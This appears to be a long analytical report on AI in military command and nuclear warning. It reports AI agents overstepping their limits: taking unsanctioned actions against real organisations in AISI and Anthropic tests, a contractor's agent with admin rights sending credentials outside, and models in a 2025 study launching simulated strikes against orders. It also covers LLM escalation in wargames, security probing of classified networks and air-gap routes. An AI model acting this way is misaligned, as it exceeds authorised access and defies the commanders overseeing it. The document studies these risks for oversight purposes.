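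The clearest public description of an AI's permissions in military systems is of Claude before its removal, when it could read and advise but had no command access. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official quoted in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, said the military used it more like a chatbot than a free-roaming agent. She said it worked on top of existing software in tightly controlled parts of a classified environment and had no connection to "effectors", the military term for weapons and other equipment that produces an effect.

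Newer projects apply AI advice to more urgent work. One agentic tool is meant to give commanders new target options within seconds, according to Defense One's *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026). The Pentagon is also looking for AI that can track space and missile threats using classified intelligence and other sources, according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*. Such a tool would work on much the same problem as early warning, even if its users kept it outside the formal warning system.

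The Army has begun to let AI agents act on its networks, but not with weapons. Army Cyber Command set up Task Force Lexington in April 2026 to build agents for jobs such as data engineer and network analyst. The agents practise in a closed test environment before working inside the Army's part of the Pentagon network, according to DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026). Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, said that none had strayed so far. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) reports him saying that all of the work has a human in the loop for now. A governance board decides which tasks an agent may later do unsupervised, and Eubank says he plans to "incrementally reduce the guardrails over time".

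It is hard to tell how closely people now supervise the agents. Ceder (2026), in *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*, reports that the agent teams check in with people daily, and that an agent can do in two days what took an analytics support officer six months. If both are right, one day's check might have to cover three months of an officer's work. Reviewers either approve each step, which loses much of the speed, or look at samples and summaries.

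Project Griffin, another Army programme, would go further by having agents take in data from the Army's network sensors and carry out defensive actions automatically. The case for this is that attackers already use AI and will not wait for an analyst to read an alert. But an agent that can block intruders could presumably also block a headquarters by mistake. *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes an Army official who worried that an enemy might attack the agents themselves, so that "a bunch of agents roaming around" would leave the Army more exposed.

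None of these projects gives an AI authority over combat forces, and Annett and Giordano (2025), in *The Agentic Database and Military Command*, argue that none should. They call it "insubordination by algorithm" when an AI goes beyond its commander's intent, and they consider autonomous agents unsuitable as the main drivers of military command. In civil air traffic control, people still give pilots their instructions.

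Much less is public about other countries. NATO acquired Maven in March 2025, according to Il Foglio's *Trump over dinner with Amodei* (2026). In 2024 the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine described software called Lavender that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants for possible strikes. The Israeli army replied that its systems only help analysts cross-check intelligence. Reuters reported the same year that researchers linked to China's army had adapted Llama, an openly available model from the American company Meta, for intelligence work. Their paper is evidence of interest, but it does not establish that any headquarters used the adapted model.

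### Access opened by carelessness

On 29 October 2026 the magazine WIRED reported, citing unnamed sources, that a contractor from the consulting company Accenture had connected a personal account for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to a Pentagon system that several intelligence agencies use. The system was live and on NIPRNet. The contractor gave the agent a login so that it could automate writing code and setting up cloud servers. According to The Vanguard USA's *Contractor's Claude agent ran on a DOD network, WIRED says* (2026), this gave the agent administrative rights and let it bypass the normal login checks. The agent ran for about two months before anyone identified it.

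During that time the agent appears to have sent the contractor's login details, other passwords and a map of NIPRNet to an outside website. NIST had earlier rated the site high-risk because of a security weakness. A network map can help an attacker find the most important machines. Jake Williams, a former NSA hacker, warned that unclassified details can add up to information that would be secret if written down in one place. *'It’s 100 percent a national security threat'* (Collins, 2026) also cites WIRED's sources as saying that staff did not treat the discovery as urgent.

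Accenture rejects the allegations, saying they "were thoroughly and independently investigated and found to be without merit" and that it met its legal and contractual obligations. It did not name the investigators. IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* (2026) points out that the company also did not make clear whether it was denying that the contractor had connected the agent at all. The Pentagon declined to comment on its systems. Sources told WIRED that Accenture should have reported the incident within 72 hours, but nobody has publicly established that the reporting rule applied.

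There is no public evidence that anyone exploited the website's weakness or stole classified information, or that the agent or anyone else used the weakness to reach SIPRNet or JWICS. By these accounts, the agent was doing the job the contractor had given it, so the case is poor evidence about misaligned AI.

If WIRED's sources are right, the episode is much better evidence about oversight. A person with a valid login let the agent in, so it did not have to defeat any defence, and its activity then appeared on the network as that person's. Administrative rights are a form of command access, in this case over servers and code. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic may not have mattered much. WIRED dates the episode only to earlier in the year, so it could have begun before the March ban on Claude. Even if it began later, a ban on a supplier would not in itself detect an employee's private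 account.

### Access taken without permission

Break-ins by human hackers give some idea of what an AI would face if it tried to enter these systems without permission. Early in 2026, hackers got into Cloud One, the cloud platform the Air Force uses for operations, logistics, maintenance records, weapons tracking and personnel data. One unnamed person familiar with the incident told the Associated Press (2026) that it was a minor nuisance and had not affected classified or mission-critical systems. The Pentagon's cyber defenders have dealt with the threat, according to the same person, while White House security staff continue to investigate.

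That assessment may be fair, and no one has reported that the intruders changed anything. Still, false data on a platform that tracks weapons and maintenance could do more harm than stolen data. A squadron that loses its maintenance records knows it has to inspect its aircraft, but if the records wrongly show that a repair was completed, it may fly an aircraft that still needs the repair.

In a separate breach, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Pentagon personnel breach — undetected for months — renews cyber standard scrutiny*, unauthorised users had access to sensitive Pentagon personnel records for roughly nine months before they were discovered. This delay and the two months in the contractor case suggest that intruders in unclassified systems can go unnoticed for a long time. An AI would need only a small part of that time if it worked much faster than a person. But these breaches are weak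 evidence about networks such as those used for missile warning, which the Pentagon presumably puts far more effort into protecting.

Air traffic systems have been breached too. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2009 that a computer virus had spread from the FAA's office networks into air traffic systems in 2006, and that the agency had to shut down some of them in Alaska. In 2015 GAO found significant weaknesses in the FAA's protections against unauthorised access. The FAA has replaced some of the equipment since then, so neither finding describes its present defences. The Alaska case still shows the kind of failure that matters most here, because a virus that had not been aimed at aviation crossed from an office network into an operational one.

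How much an AI could add to this depends on how well it can find flaws in software. In a 2026 test, American intelligence agencies ran Anthropic's model Mythos against their own classified systems, and it found vulnerabilities within hours, according to one unnamed official quoted in the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). The official added that Mythos had not necessarily been able to exploit the flaws in that time. Senator Mark Warner made a much stronger claim at a hearing in June, that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours. He attributed this to the general who heads both the NSA and US Cyber Command. The NSA declined to comment.

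According to the official, Mythos produced a list of weaknesses that a skilled attacker would still have to turn into access. According to Warner, Mythos gained that access itself. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*, stresses that the agencies were probing their own defences and that no outsider broke in. This weakens the result as evidence about air gaps in particular. If the agencies started the model on the classified side, the test measured how well the systems resist an intruder who is already inside, and did not test the air gap.

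Other companies' models have this skill too. More than 100 security specialists and executives wrote to the administration in June that Mythos models are "quite good" at finding and using software flaws but "not uniquely good". They wanted wider access to the models so that defenders could find and repair flaws first. That helps most where repair is quick. An agency that needs months to test a change to a critical system may have a long list of known flaws and no safe way to fix them all at once.

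An AI also has to attempt an intrusion for its skill to matter. DefenseScoop's report on the Army's agents refers to incidents in which agents from leading AI companies escaped human oversight and hacked outside organisations, so this has already happened on ordinary networks.

### What an air gap stops

An air gap removes the path that most remote intrusions depend on. Someone on the internet cannot send instructions to a computer inside, and software inside cannot send anything back. A capable AI agent usually depends on a large model running in a company's data centre, and it works by trying something, reading the result and trying again, which it cannot do across an air gap. It could not simply copy itself inside either, because a model of that size needs a lot of specialised hardware.

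But people constantly have to move material onto classified networks, including software updates, new maps, fresh intelligence and fixes for known flaws. Much of it starts on a less protected network. WIRED noted that developers often test tools on NIPRNet before moving them to SIPRNet or JWICS. Williams's main concern about the contractor case was that code written by the agent might behave normally on the unclassified network and do something malicious after such a transfer. Nobody has reported that this happened. Testing on the first network would not reveal the problem, so to prevent it a reviewer would have to find it by reading the code.

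Malicious software has reached isolated networks before. In 2008 a malicious program spread through American military networks, including classified ones. William Lynn, then deputy defence secretary, disclosed this two years later. Around 2010 the sabotage program Stuxnet reached the isolated control network of an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, where it damaged centrifuges while the operators' screens falsely showed normal readings. Both programs had to operate on their own once inside. Stuxnet's makers, widely believed to be American and Israeli, needed detailed knowledge of that plant and extensive preparation. Sceptics can reasonably cite Stuxnet as a sign of how hard such an attack is, while their critics can cite it as a sign that an air gap alone will not stop one. An AI that shortened the preparation would weaken the sceptics' argument.

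Information can cross an air gap without any harmful software, as when a chatbot's output reaches nuclear planning by the route Shanahan describes. ExecutiveGov reports that the Pentagon is planning a pilot in which AI-aided software helps classify and declassify documents. If the pilot succeeds, the software will become the department's authoritative reference for original classification decisions. A classification mistake could then put secret material on a network not meant to protect it, even with every air gap intact.

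The Pentagon's agreements with eight companies put AI models inside the air gap around its classified networks. The gap still keeps outsiders from directing a model and keeps the model from contacting anyone outside. It does not limit what the model can reach within those networks, which depends on the permissions that administrators give it and on the barriers between internal systems.

Old equipment offers a different kind of protection. Until 2019 the US Air Force used eight-inch floppy disks in a system that passes messages to nuclear forces. A machine with no internet address is hard to reach remotely, and knowing how one old system works may not help an intruder attack another. American nuclear command has roughly 250 systems, and their variety might force an attacker to start again many times.

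The same age makes a system harder to defend once someone gets near it. Manufacturers stop issuing fixes, the engineers who understood the code retire, and the hardware may not be able to run software that watches for intruders. Staff then add newer devices so that the old machine can exchange data with modern ones, and each addition is another possible way in. The FAA, whose network is also old, faces these problems while it moves to internet-protocol technology. Being obscure probably also protects these systems less than it used to, since an AI can work through unfamiliar code much faster than a person.

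Modernisation fixes many of these weaknesses but tends to remove the variety among systems. When Maven replaces several older systems, its owners have only one product to repair and monitor, which improves security. But a compromise of that product would affect everyone who uses it.

### What secrecy leaves unknown

The most important facts about the classified side are not public. The government has not published what Mythos found, how far into the systems it got or how many of the flaws remain. No public account of the models that replaced Claude is as clear as Kahn's description of Claude, so outsiders cannot tell whether ChatGPT or Grok can do more than read and advise in Maven. They also cannot check which of the many ordinary networks that feed information to American nuclear command now carry AI-written assessments, or whether any AI agent has an account that gives it access to nuclear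 command.

Officials have good reasons for this secrecy, because a list of weaknesses would help an attacker. But it also hides most successes and failures from the public. The public knows about the contractor's agent because people talked to a magazine, and about the Mythos test because a senator mentioned it at a banking committee hearing. A classified network with no reported intrusions may be well defended, or its owners may have kept intrusions secret or never noticed them. The uncertainty is greater for Russia and China, and an American president trying to judge a warning would have to allow for the possibility that an AI had access to their systems too.

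## How AI models behave when given authority to act

No armed force is publicly known to have let a general-purpose AI model decide whether to fight. Researchers have instead studied how models make such decisions in wargames, where a model reads about a crisis and picks its moves from a list. Wargames are one of the few ways to test, though only in simulation, Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI that behaves well in small matters will also behave well in large ones.

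### The first experiments

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had AI models run eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days. The countries were named after colours and had simplified versions of real countries' histories and aims. In each simulation, one model ran all eight. The team tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 Chat and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm. Each model went through ten simulations from each of three starting points (a calm world, an invasion and a cyberattack), for a total of 150.

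Every day a country could send any number of messages and take up to three other actions. The 27 possible moves ranged from trade talks to a full nuclear attack. The team sorted them into six levels of severity and gave level *x* a score of 2^*x* − 4. De-escalation scored −2, the status quo 0, posturing 4, non-violent escalation 12, violence 28 and nuclear attack 60. A country's daily total was the sum of its moves' scores. A country would need 30 de-escalating moves to offset one nuclear attack, which would take ten days at three a day.

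All five models escalated at the start, and none later de-escalated by a statistically significant amount. GPT-3.5's average escalation score in the calm scenario rose from about 10 to 26. In some runs with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the score rose by more than half in a single day, and the team found no pattern that predicted these jumps. The scoring scale may explain part of the early escalation, since it adds four points for posturing and subtracts only two for a conciliatory move.

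GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons in the simulations. In the calm scenario, nuclear attacks made up about 0.2 per cent of the moves by GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 Chat, and about 7 per cent of those by GPT-4-Base, which lacks GPT-4's later training. GPT-4-Base once justified an attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it." No company would sell GPT-4-Base as a military adviser, but the difference between its behaviour and GPT-4's suggests that much of a model's restraint comes from later training, which other people can undo.

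*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared how people and three OpenAI models responded to the same fictional crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. The human players were 214 people with national security backgrounds, divided into 48 teams. Players advised the president, first recommending rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon, and then a response after the weapon had misfired and caused casualties among Chinese militia crews. The two rounds offered 21 possible actions in total, none of them nuclear. For each set-up, a model played 80 games, usually by writing out the discussion of an imaginary six-person team.

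GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 did so for ten, and GPT-4o, the newest of the three, for nine. The models were more cautious than people in some ways and less cautious in others. All three were more likely to recommend holding fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the new weapon pick targets automatically.

Two other results matter more for using AI on a military staff. When the team added the president's instructions to the briefing, which were to protect American lives, limit damage to the fleet and avoid escalation, in that order, GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often, and the other two models less often recommended holding fire. This may be defensible, since the list puts American lives first, but a president who had asked for restraint might not expect it. The team also found that describing the imaginary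 players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to their decisions, so a model that writes both sides of a staff discussion apparently doesn't supply the disagreement that makes such a discussion useful.

### Nuclear crises between newer models

Those models are now several generations old. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play against one another as leaders of two nuclear powers resembling the Cold War superpowers. Each pair met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides chose without seeing the other's choice. The 30 options were eight kinds of concession, a return to the starting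 position, and 21 escalating steps, from a diplomatic protest to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities.

In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side reached or passed the step of firing a nuclear weapon at a military target. Payne describes this as tactical nuclear use, but two of the higher steps are threats against cities, so a game could count towards the 95 per cent without either side firing a nuclear weapon. No model ever chose any of the eight concessions, even when losing badly. When one side made a nuclear move, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

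All-out nuclear war occurred three times in the games. Gemini chose it once. The other two cases resulted from a rule that simulates accidents by occasionally replacing a nuclear-level move with one up to three steps higher on the escalation scale. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one of those games and a campaign of tactical strikes in the other.

GPT-5.2 changed most between settings. In games with no deadline, it reached the nuclear-strike step 17 per cent of the time and lost every match against another model. With a deadline, it reached that step every time and won six out of eight matches. Someone who had tested it only without deadlines would have thought it almost too cautious. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not account for this kind of change, although Payne admits that the games with deadlines also had different stories, which may have caused some of it.

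The rules also rewarded escalation. The side that chose the higher step gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two choices, and enough territory won the game. Mutual destruction ended a game only if both sides chose all-out war on the same turn, so a side that chose it alone could win. In a real war that would be much less likely, because submarines carrying nuclear missiles could retaliate. In one scenario, the briefing warned that the enemy might attack within hours, that whoever struck first would probably survive, and that success required "decisive nuclear action". Gemini accepted the briefing and chose all-out war. An official in a real warning centre would try to find out whether the intelligence was true, but none of the game's 30 options allowed this.

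At low levels of conflict, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time. Once the crisis turned nuclear, it usually did more than it had announced. Bluffing an enemy is a normal part of such a game, and Payne's models had no superior to report to, so this does not show that Claude would mislead its own commander. But the other side could infer little about Claude's behaviour later in a crisis from its good behaviour early on.

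### Asking a model for advice

Armed forces mostly use language models as advisers, and *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested them in a role closer to that. Researchers from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington and the company Scale AI asked eight models what a country should do in 151 scenarios, about half involving a crisis and the rest involving arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. They changed the country and added sentences to turn these scenarios into 9,514 questions, then asked each model every question five times, for about 380,000 answers. In a crisis, a model could recommend no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force.

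Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 per cent of its crisis answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common. Threats and use together ranged from 8 per cent of answers for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models.

These figures look far more reassuring than Payne's, but they are rates per answer, whereas his are rates per long game, in which one nuclear move is enough to count. If a model had a 2 per cent chance of choosing a nuclear strike on each turn, independently of the others, it would do so at least once in about a third of 20-turn games. A low rate per answer is therefore less reassuring if an armed force consults the model throughout a crisis.

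The models also gave inconsistent answers. A model's five answers to the same crisis question all matched only 43 per cent of the time. For 24 per cent of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, and for DeepSeek the figure was 42 per cent. An officer who asked only once could not tell that asking again might have produced the opposite advice. Consistency did not guarantee restraint either, since Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers and recommended nuclear use most often, although it also recommended no escalation more often than any other model.

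Details of the question also changed the advice. Models recommended nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and about 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in policy, and Jensen and colleagues do not call it bias. It is harder to defend the models' response to added sentences that said the country's survival was at stake and mentioned a nuclear strike as a possible response. When the strike mentioned was strategic, these sentences raised the share of nuclear recommendations by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM, with no significant effect on the other five models. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

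The effect of an AI system's advice depends on the person who reads it. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe two US Army exercises from July 2025 in which officers could consult an AI system. In one, strategists planning a response to a Chinese cyberattack settled on a policy far less aggressive than the system had first recommended. In the other, a team adopted an AI plan that ignored the limits on its resources and took half an hour to notice. One member still defended the plan because "the machine said it was okay", an example of automation bias. Wilcox and Metcalf call this evidence anecdotal, and two exercises cannot establish which outcome is more common. But they show why a model's recommendation in a test is a poor predictor of what a staff would do with it. When a model plays the leader, no person reviews its first answer before it becomes the decision.

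### What the games can and cannot show

In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) object to calling these experiments wargames. Armed forces hold wargames to learn how people judge a crisis under pressure, and a game between two models produces data only about models. This is a strong objection to using the results to predict what presidents would do, but a much weaker one here, because this section is about how models behave.

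Panda and Reddie suggest that models may escalate because they learn from published writing on nuclear strategy, which contains much more about threats and resolve than about how to accept a defeat. Governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, but they express their doubts in private, so those doubts are missing from what models learn from. Nobody has tested this explanation by training a model on different material.

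These games have no real casualties, and models may act differently if they recognise that. Rivera and colleagues told their models that their actions would have real consequences and did not mention a simulation, but country names like Red and Purple are a fairly strong hint. A model that recognises a game may play more boldly than it would otherwise, or more carefully if it thinks the game is a safety test. The experiments can't separate these two effects.

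The list of moves also affects the results. A model in a game can launch a nuclear weapon only if the designer lists that move. To check how much this mattered, Jensen and colleagues repeated some questions with "None of the above" as an extra choice. The models chose it in 12 of 64 crisis answers. Across all topics they proposed 40 alternatives, mostly combinations or conditional versions of the listed options, such as diplomacy backed by pressure, and only one had a nuclear element. So a fixed list probably makes models look somewhat cruder than they are. It can also make them look safer, because an agent with real accounts and tools isn't limited to a list and could make moves that no designer thought of.

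For these reasons, the absolute numbers are not very reliable, and Payne's 21 games are too few to give precise percentages. Comparisons within one experiment are more reliable. If adding one alarming sentence to a question changes the same model's advice, the artificial setting can't fully explain the change, because it was present both times. The games are therefore good evidence that a model's restraint depends on circumstances, but they can't reliably predict how often a model in a real headquarters would recommend a nuclear strike.

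### Conduct outside the games

In the summer of 2026, two organisations reported what AI agents had done with real tools during tests of the agents' computer security skills. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, recorded unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations in 10 of 122 test runs (*Incident Report*, 2026). Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during tests (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026).

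Neither report mentions a military system or gives a rate that would apply elsewhere. AISI found such behaviour in about 8 per cent of its runs, while Anthropic found it in only six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed. Both organisations had switched off safeguards that the public versions of these models have, and AISI used a particularly hard task with few restrictions. AISI says it cannot yet judge how likely such behaviour is in other conditions.

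The Anthropic cases do offer some evidence of how models behave when the stakes are real. Anthropic had wrongly told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, so they mistook real systems for part of the exercise. An older model carried on after recognising that its target was real. A newer one noticed signs that the target was real but convinced itself otherwise, and the newest stopped. Anthropic says this may show improvement but warns against reading much into three cases. A later result points the other way. AISI (2026) found in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took unsanctioned actions in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

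A military AI could also confuse exercises with real events. Armed forces regularly run exercises on the equipment they would use in war, often with realistic simulated data. An agent might ignore a real alert because it took it for a drill, or respond to a drill as if it were an attack.

### Error, excess of zeal, and goals of its own

Preventing such harm requires knowing what causes it. Suppose the AI watching the cargo plane in the earlier radar example has command access and fires. It may have made an honest error, mistaking a missing transponder code for a sign of an attack while trying to do what its operators wanted. Or it may have pursued its task of protecting the base too zealously, treating the commander's approval as an obstacle even though it had identified the track as doubtful and registered that the commander was still on the telephone. The remaining possibility is that it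 had a goal nobody had given it, such as keeping itself in operation, and fired to serve that goal.

The plane is lost in every case, but the remedies differ. A second radar might have corrected the honest error. The overzealous system had already registered the doubt, so a second radar would not have stopped it, but a firing circuit that stays off until the commander turns a key would have. A system with its own goals is the hardest to guard against, because better instructions would not help and it might behave well until it had enough authority to do otherwise. Torges fears a misaligned system of this kind in command of an automated force.

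Plenty of evidence shows that current models make honest errors. Examples include the chatbot error behind the false report about a Chinese ship, the Army team's unworkable plan, and Anthropic's models mistaking their situation for a simulation.

The best explanation of the unsanctioned actions is that the agents pursued their assigned tasks too zealously. AISI concluded that the agents were fundamentally trying to complete the task they had been set, and that nobody had instructed them to deceive anyone. In some runs, faulty instructions had made the task look impossible by legitimate means, but agents also overstepped in runs where they had what they needed. The security specialist Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior", presumably after the genie who grants a wish literally and harms the person who made it. Anthropic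 likewise reports no sign that its models were pursuing goals of their own. The company has an interest in that conclusion, but AISI, which does not sell models, gave a similar explanation for its own cases.

The two causes can also combine. Anthropic's models were wrong about where they were, but the company says one of them also went further than it ideally should have, whatever it believed. A better briefing would have corrected the mistake but might not have stopped that model from going as far as it did.

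The same explanation fits most of the nuclear strikes in the wargames, since the models were trying to win under rules that rewarded escalation. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a more troubling result from a 2025 study of 12 models, including GPT-4o and o1, in which some launched simulated nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. Even this doesn't establish that the models had goals of their own, because a model might disobey a new order to carry out the mission it was given first. A real strike would do the same harm either way, but the distinction matters to engineers because a model that disobeyed for this reason might obey if its instructions made clear which order takes priority.

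The evidence on whether current models have independent goals is weak in both directions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a pilot assessment of the risk from misaligned agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR, which evaluates AI models independently, later examined the claim in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in the company's models was low as of July. In that report, Anthropic raised its rating from "very low" to "low" but noted that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low".

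METR published *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on 20 October 2026. Its best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. METR called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that are not in the public version, METR also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

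A risk that is low because a model lacks ability may not stay low in the next model or in a different job. Access to military command would give a model weapons and communications that it might lack the skill to obtain on its own.

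## False alarms in missile warning and the people who caught them

Missile warning systems have several times reported nuclear attacks that were not happening, and people decided not to believe them. Exercise data caused one false alarm in November 1979, a faulty chip caused a series of them in mid-1980, and sunlight on clouds caused one in the Soviet Union in September 1983. None of these alarms involved AI, but they are the best available evidence on whether human judgment stops a machine's error when people have only minutes to decide.

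The American system at that time had four command posts: the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, which analysed the data; Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles; a command centre at the Pentagon; and a backup in Maryland. Duty officers discussed anything odd in a telephone call called a missile display conference. If the threat looked possible, a threat assessment conference brought in senior officers, and a missile attack conference would have brought in the president. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report to the Senate, counted 3,703 routine display conferences in the 18 months to June 1980. Another 147 dealt with detections that might have threatened North America. Only four alarms led to a threat assessment conference and none led to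 a missile attack conference, so these officers routinely dismissed false indications.

### Exercise data, November 1979

On the morning of 9 November 1979, data from a simulated Soviet attack got into NORAD's live warning computer, which automatically passed it on to the other command posts. The screens showed 1,400 approaching missiles, according to the National Security Archive, an institute that publishes declassified documents.

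*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979), a White House file, contains Defence Secretary Harold Brown's explanation to President Carter. Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed evidence inconsistent with a real mass attack. The warning satellites were working normally and showed no launches, and working radars had detected none of the more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on NORAD's display. A threat assessment conference judged the attack spurious in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* puts the time NORAD took to rule out an attack at eight minutes.

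On 3 October, a radar wrongly identified an old rocket body falling out of orbit as a missile fired from a submarine off Oregon. William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, took the Pentagon's call at four in the morning. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) quotes him as wondering "how to use the remaining four or five minutes". In an attack from that close, the first missile might have landed within the six minutes that November's conference took to reach its conclusion.

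Some forces reacted before the conference had finished. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president or the defence secretary on board, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Kimball (2019) writes that American bombers and missile forces went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that nobody had ordered a higher alert for any nuclear forces. Brown had reason to reassure the president, but he was also in a better position than Kimball to know.

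NORAD never found out exactly what went wrong. Its commander wrote four months later that tests had failed to reproduce the fault, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it (Hartinger, 1980). NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing, but the request failed for lack of money. After the alarm it got a separate test centre, which cost $16 million according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981).

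### A faulty chip, June 1980

NORAD checked its lines to the other command posts by constantly sending them a blank attack message, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In late May 1980, a 46-cent chip began replacing some zeros with 2s. On 28 May, SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds. Nobody raised an alert, but NORAD began to investigate.

At about 2:25 a.m. on 3 June, the SAC screen showed two submarine-launched missiles and, 18 seconds later, 200. According to Hart and Goldwater, SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. But within about two minutes, SAC ordered its bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. SAC's screen cleared, then showed 2,020 land-based missiles. Twelve minutes after the first alarm, the Pentagon's screen showed 200 submarine-launched missiles, then 220 land-based ones that had supposedly already landed.

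Officers had good reasons to doubt the alarm. The sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and different command posts saw different numbers. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another of Brown's memos to Carter, explains that the duty officers suspected a false alarm from the start because sensor readings appeared on the same boards as the computer's output. NORAD's own screen received its data by another route and never showed the false missiles. This helped NORAD judge the alarm correctly, but it also kept NORAD from seeing what it was sending to everyone else.

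The incident still lasted 33 minutes. In his reconstruction, *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), Pavel Podvig, who studies Russian nuclear forces, finds no reasonable explanation for its length. By 2:40, NORAD had apparently told the others three times that it saw no attack. But nine minutes later the Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference, which led the Pacific Command's airborne command post to take off. Hart and Goldwater write that the officer wanted to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat, an explanation Podvig considers too generous.

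The false alarm may also have nearly reached the president. Brzezinski later said that Odom called him at three in the morning to report a Soviet attack, then called again to put the number of missiles at 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive's 2012 account places this in November 1979, but Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. June fits the hour better because the November alarm began shortly before 9 a.m., according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*.

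On 6 June, NORAD ran its equipment in the same configuration, hoping to reproduce the fault, and the false missiles appeared again. SAC again sent its crews to start their engines, although people now knew that the system was producing errors. SAC kept its alert going for 13 minutes after the display conference had ended.

NORAD then changed the test message so that it no longer resembled an attack report, added software to check outgoing messages, and installed a screen showing what it was sending. SAC had instructed its duty officer to alert the crews at any indication of an attack. It now required the officer, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's report with the direct sensor data first. These changes dealt with one fault, but GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, a summary of testimony from 1985, reports that false events continued.

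### Sunlight on clouds, September 1983

On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the control centre for the Soviet Union's warning satellites. One satellite reported a missile launch from Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, then reported four more. The computers had already alerted the General Staff, but Petrov had to judge within about ten minutes whether the attack was real, according to Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It*. Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* says he decided in less than five minutes that the alarm was false.

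Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* reports that Petrov judged the alarm false mainly because it showed only five missiles, and he expected a real American attack to begin with a barrage. He also distrusted the satellite system. Ground radar showed nothing unusual, but it would not have picked up real missiles until some minutes later, so the lack of a detection was weak evidence when he decided. Petrov also spoke of "a funny feeling in my gut". Investigators later found that the satellite had mistaken sunlight reflected from cloud tops for a launch, according to a newspaper account kept by the National Security Archive.

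Many accounts credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war, and some, including Getto (2026) in *The Charge of the Silicon Brigade*, say he did not report the alarm up the chain of command. But Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, finds that he did report it, as a false alarm. Podvig also explains why reporting it as a real attack would probably not have led directly to a launch. The General Staff would have had to validate the alarm and call the political and military leaders, who could then have issued a preliminary command. That command made it technically possible to send a launch order but did not order a launch. After that, the normal procedure was to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.

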